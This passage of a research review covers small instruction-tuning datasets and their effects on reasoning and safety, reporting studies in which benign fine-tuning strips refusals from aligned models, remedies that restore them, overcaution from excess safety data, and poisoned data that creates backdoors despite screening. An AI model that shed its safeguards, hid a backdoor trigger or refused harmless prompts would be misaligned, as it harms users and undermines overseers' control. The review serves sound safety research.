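Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite two small reasoning datasets from 2025, LIMO and s1, as further evidence that adaptation takes little data. Each has at most about 1,000 problems, with long worked solutions. The two datasets extend LIMA's approach from chat to hard mathematics, but both projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much stronger than LIMA's LLaMA and had already been tuned as an assistant. Their success is therefore evidence that a small dataset can bring out long reasoning in a capable model, but it doesn't show that the same examples would work with a weak one.

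Other results suggest they would work less well. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the base model that was better at a task remained better at every dataset size, and larger models gained more from additional examples. Gudibande and colleagues improved performance far more by using a larger base model than by adding imitation data.

Training a model to reason at length also seems to change it more than chat training does. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison with one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They checked how often Qwen2.5 models with only 1.5 billion parameters would have chosen a different token. Between an ordinary assistant and its base model, such disagreements become rare as the answer goes on. In this comparison they fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose again and stayed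 near 30%. The difference in size can't be the main cause, because a 1.5B model that had also learned to reason disagreed with the 32B model much less often.

Many of the disputed tokens were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually at the start of a sentence. These words are stylistic by Lin and colleagues' standard, but "wait" can be the point where a model starts to correct a mistake. When Li and colleagues had the large model begin sentences and a smaller one finish them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four hard mathematics and science tests. A few stylistic tokens can evidently determine whether an answer is right, so the share of tokens that fine-tuning changes is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

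## Effects on safety behaviour, and uses in safety experiments

Most of the tests so far use everyday prompts, so they are a weak measure of whether an assistant refuses the requests it should. Even the harmlessness ratings of Alpaca-GPT4 came from prompts that rarely invited harm. The effect of these datasets on refusals depends on the model being fine-tuned. A base model hasn't learned to refuse, so it needs examples of refusals in the data. If the model is already a finished assistant, fine-tuning can make it stop refusing requests it used to refuse.

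### Refusal examples in LIMA and Alpaca

LIMA's dataset includes only 13 refusals. Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting model on 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its answers safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and the model answered only six of those safely. The model sometimes refused, such as when asked for a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implied.

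With ten prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The test also didn't include a version of LIMA trained without the 13 examples, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed.

Stanford CRFM took down Alpaca's public demo partly because its content filters were inadequate. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many safety examples it takes to make a model like Alpaca safer. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from the cleaned Alpaca data, both alone and with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The safety examples came from questions people had written to provoke an earlier assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal.

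Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores, assigned by another model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and were much lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. The model's other abilities hardly changed. Even with 2,000 safety examples, it scored 77.1% on the reading test BoolQ, compared with 77.2% without any, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.0%, compared with 30.2%, though the latter difference could be chance.

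Too many safety examples made the model overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested it on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking where to shoot a photo. After training on 2,000 safety examples, the model treated more than half of these prompts as unsafe. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions also complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. Both results suggest that the models had partly learned to react to certain words and sentence forms rather than to harm.

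### Losing refusals to harmless data

Many developers fine-tune a finished assistant instead of a base model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this with Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary datasets meant to make models more useful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch, using the officially recommended settings for Llama, and then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers with the most harmful score:

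| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Newer models can lose even more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained the official assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca examples for five epochs. They tested refusals with HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues, and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone:

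| Model and method | Unsafe answers: before → 100 examples → 5,000 examples | MMLU: before → 100 → 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all parameters | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% → 2.4% → 44.8% | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, all parameters | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% → 4.5% → 9.1% | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

Training all parameters on 100 examples (25 updates) was enough to make both models answer most harmful requests. Llama also lost almost 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored little better than random guessing, so these settings damaged its general abilities too. Qwen is a clearer case of damage to safety behaviour in particular, because after 100 examples it had lost most of its refusals but less than five points on MMLU.

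LoRA did much less damage, perhaps partly because it made only about 16 updates with 100 examples. With 5,000 examples, Llama's unsafe answers rose to 45% while its MMLU score fell by only three points, but Qwen kept nearly all its refusals.

Fine-tuning on data other than general chat can also weaken a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe.

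### Why refusals are easy to lose

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as its parameters change, or that helpfulness conflicts with refusing. Nearly every example in Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, which could teach a model to comply in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations from recent research, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning lets a model revert toward its pretraining, which involved far more data.

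If the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, starting its answers with a refusal should make it safer. Guo and colleagues tried this on two versions of Llama 3.1 that had received extra refusal training before being fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples. When every answer had to start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 60% to 2% in one version and from 86% to 35% in the other. Further training on safety examples worked better. Ten of them cut the rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples.

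Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last step from recognition to refusal. The quick recovery supports this. In their most direct test, they copied the final layer's internal state from a model that still refused into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next token directly from that state, so copying it should restore most of the preference wherever the damage occurred.

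Models seem able to learn to refuse from a few examples, just as they can learn the chat style that LIMA taught. The results for Alpaca show that a few examples can also undo this behaviour.

### Remedies

Some of the loss of safety comes from poor training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and counted an answer as safe if it contained a refusal phrase. By adjusting settings such as the learning rate and batch size, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. A learning rate of 0.00005, which Guo and colleagues used when they trained all the parameters, was among the most damaging.

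They then kept a running average of the parameters:

averageₜ = η · averageₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) · θₜ

Here θₜ is the parameters after update t, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The average keeps some of the original model's parameters and therefore some of its safety training. Averaging reduced unsafe answers to about 3% without any safety examples.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that developers can largely avoid the loss. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) develops a theory in which safety and new capabilities compete. In this theory, when developers keep the parameters close to their original values, the trade-off depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes from those values. The two views may be compatible, since good settings reduced the loss but did not remove it.

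Mixing safety examples into harmless fine-tuning data only partly preserves a model's safety. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, the rate rose to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a short round of safety training after fine-tuning may work better, but they used other models. They also tested the retrained models on standard benchmarks, which don't measure overcaution.

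Other methods freeze the parameters that matter most for safety. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B with plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. After ordinary fine-tuning, 53.8% of these attempts succeeded. Freezing 10% of the parameters reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4%.

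They did better by first rewriting each weight matrix W in new coordinates:

W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the main directions in which the model's internal states vary when it processes harmful requests and refusals. In these coordinates, the safety behaviour should depend on fewer numbers. Freezing 10% of the numbers reduced the success rate to 14.7%.

Other methods work on the data or the finished model. Wang, Li and colleagues select training data by its overall distribution rather than scoring examples one at a time (*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*). *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* proposes repairing the model after training, on the view that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. These studies use different models, attacks and measures, so comparing their percentages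 can't show which remedy is best.

### One dataset for many base models

Stanford CRFM released Alpaca's data partly so that academics could run controlled comparisons. Researchers who want to compare base models as assistants have to fine-tune them first, and using the same examples for all of them keeps differences in fine-tuning data from affecting the comparison.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, used Alpaca-GPT4 in this way to test whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They trained 22 open base models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on 10,000 of its examples. They first removed refusals and references to being an AI, so that the models would comply with requests to argue for a policy. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which their developers had already fine-tuned.

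Almost 26,000 American adults took part. A message from a model of average size moved readers' views by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points. The advantage of larger models shrank toward zero when the researchers accounted for whether the messages were coherent, on topic and on the correct side.

Instruction tuning is supposed to teach a model to write coherently and stay on topic, so the choice of dataset could affect this result. If Alpaca-GPT4 suits large base models better than small ones, some of the apparent effect of model size comes from the data. In a pilot study with 2,325 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between versions of Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca-GPT4, on two other datasets or by Meta. But the pilot used only one base model and 30 messages per version. Xu and colleagues also found that the best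 model for generating training responses can depend on which model is being fine-tuned.

A dataset can also hide the habits of the teacher model. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Vicuna inherited some of ChatGPT's refusals from the conversations it was trained on. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the obvious refusals, but a filter for phrases such as "As an AI language model" may miss hedging, which could make a political message less persuasive.

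### Harmless prompts for contrast

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use Alpaca's instructions as a supply of harmless prompts. To find out how a model represents harmful requests, they can compare its average internal state on harmful and harmless prompts:

direction = mean(h | harmful prompts) − mean(h | harmless prompts)

Here h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer and token. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, not just harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are short commands and many of the Alpaca prompts include an input text, the result will partly represent length and format. Alpaca also contains impossible tasks, such as writing a title for a missing article. A good assistant should decline these too, so they make the harmless set more like the harmful one.

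Guo and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to choose a fair contrast, although they used science questions instead of Alpaca. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to changes in its parameters. A single direction accounted for 49% of this sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers, which they take as evidence that refusal depends on a narrow mechanism. But refusals are often worded more alike than science answers, which could produce the same pattern.

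Harmless prompts can also reveal flaws in a harmfulness scorer. Bianchi and colleagues kept 50 Alpaca prompts out of training as a control, and their scorer rated ordinary answers to them as harmful. It had been trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm. A second version, trained with an additional 2,000 helpful examples, gave the Alpaca answers low scores, and its scores still showed that safety examples helped.

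Whether researchers find that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals can depend on the dataset they choose. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that 18.5% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but only 0.2% were after fine-tuning on about as many examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset. The two models had similar MT-Bench scores. ORCA was slightly more similar than Alpaca to a set of safety examples, but both similarities were so close to zero that they probably don't explain the difference in unsafe answers.

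### What screening can miss

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can screen the training data for harmful content. But the results for Alpaca and Dolly show that a dataset can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even if the data contains no harmful content. A grader like AlpaGasus's, which scores accuracy, isn't designed to detect this effect.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) found that training data can pass screening and still make a small research model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect alone can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. Developers therefore need to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data. Testing with harmful requests would reveal the kind of loss that Qi and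 colleagues measured, but could miss a backdoor that appears only in particular circumstances.
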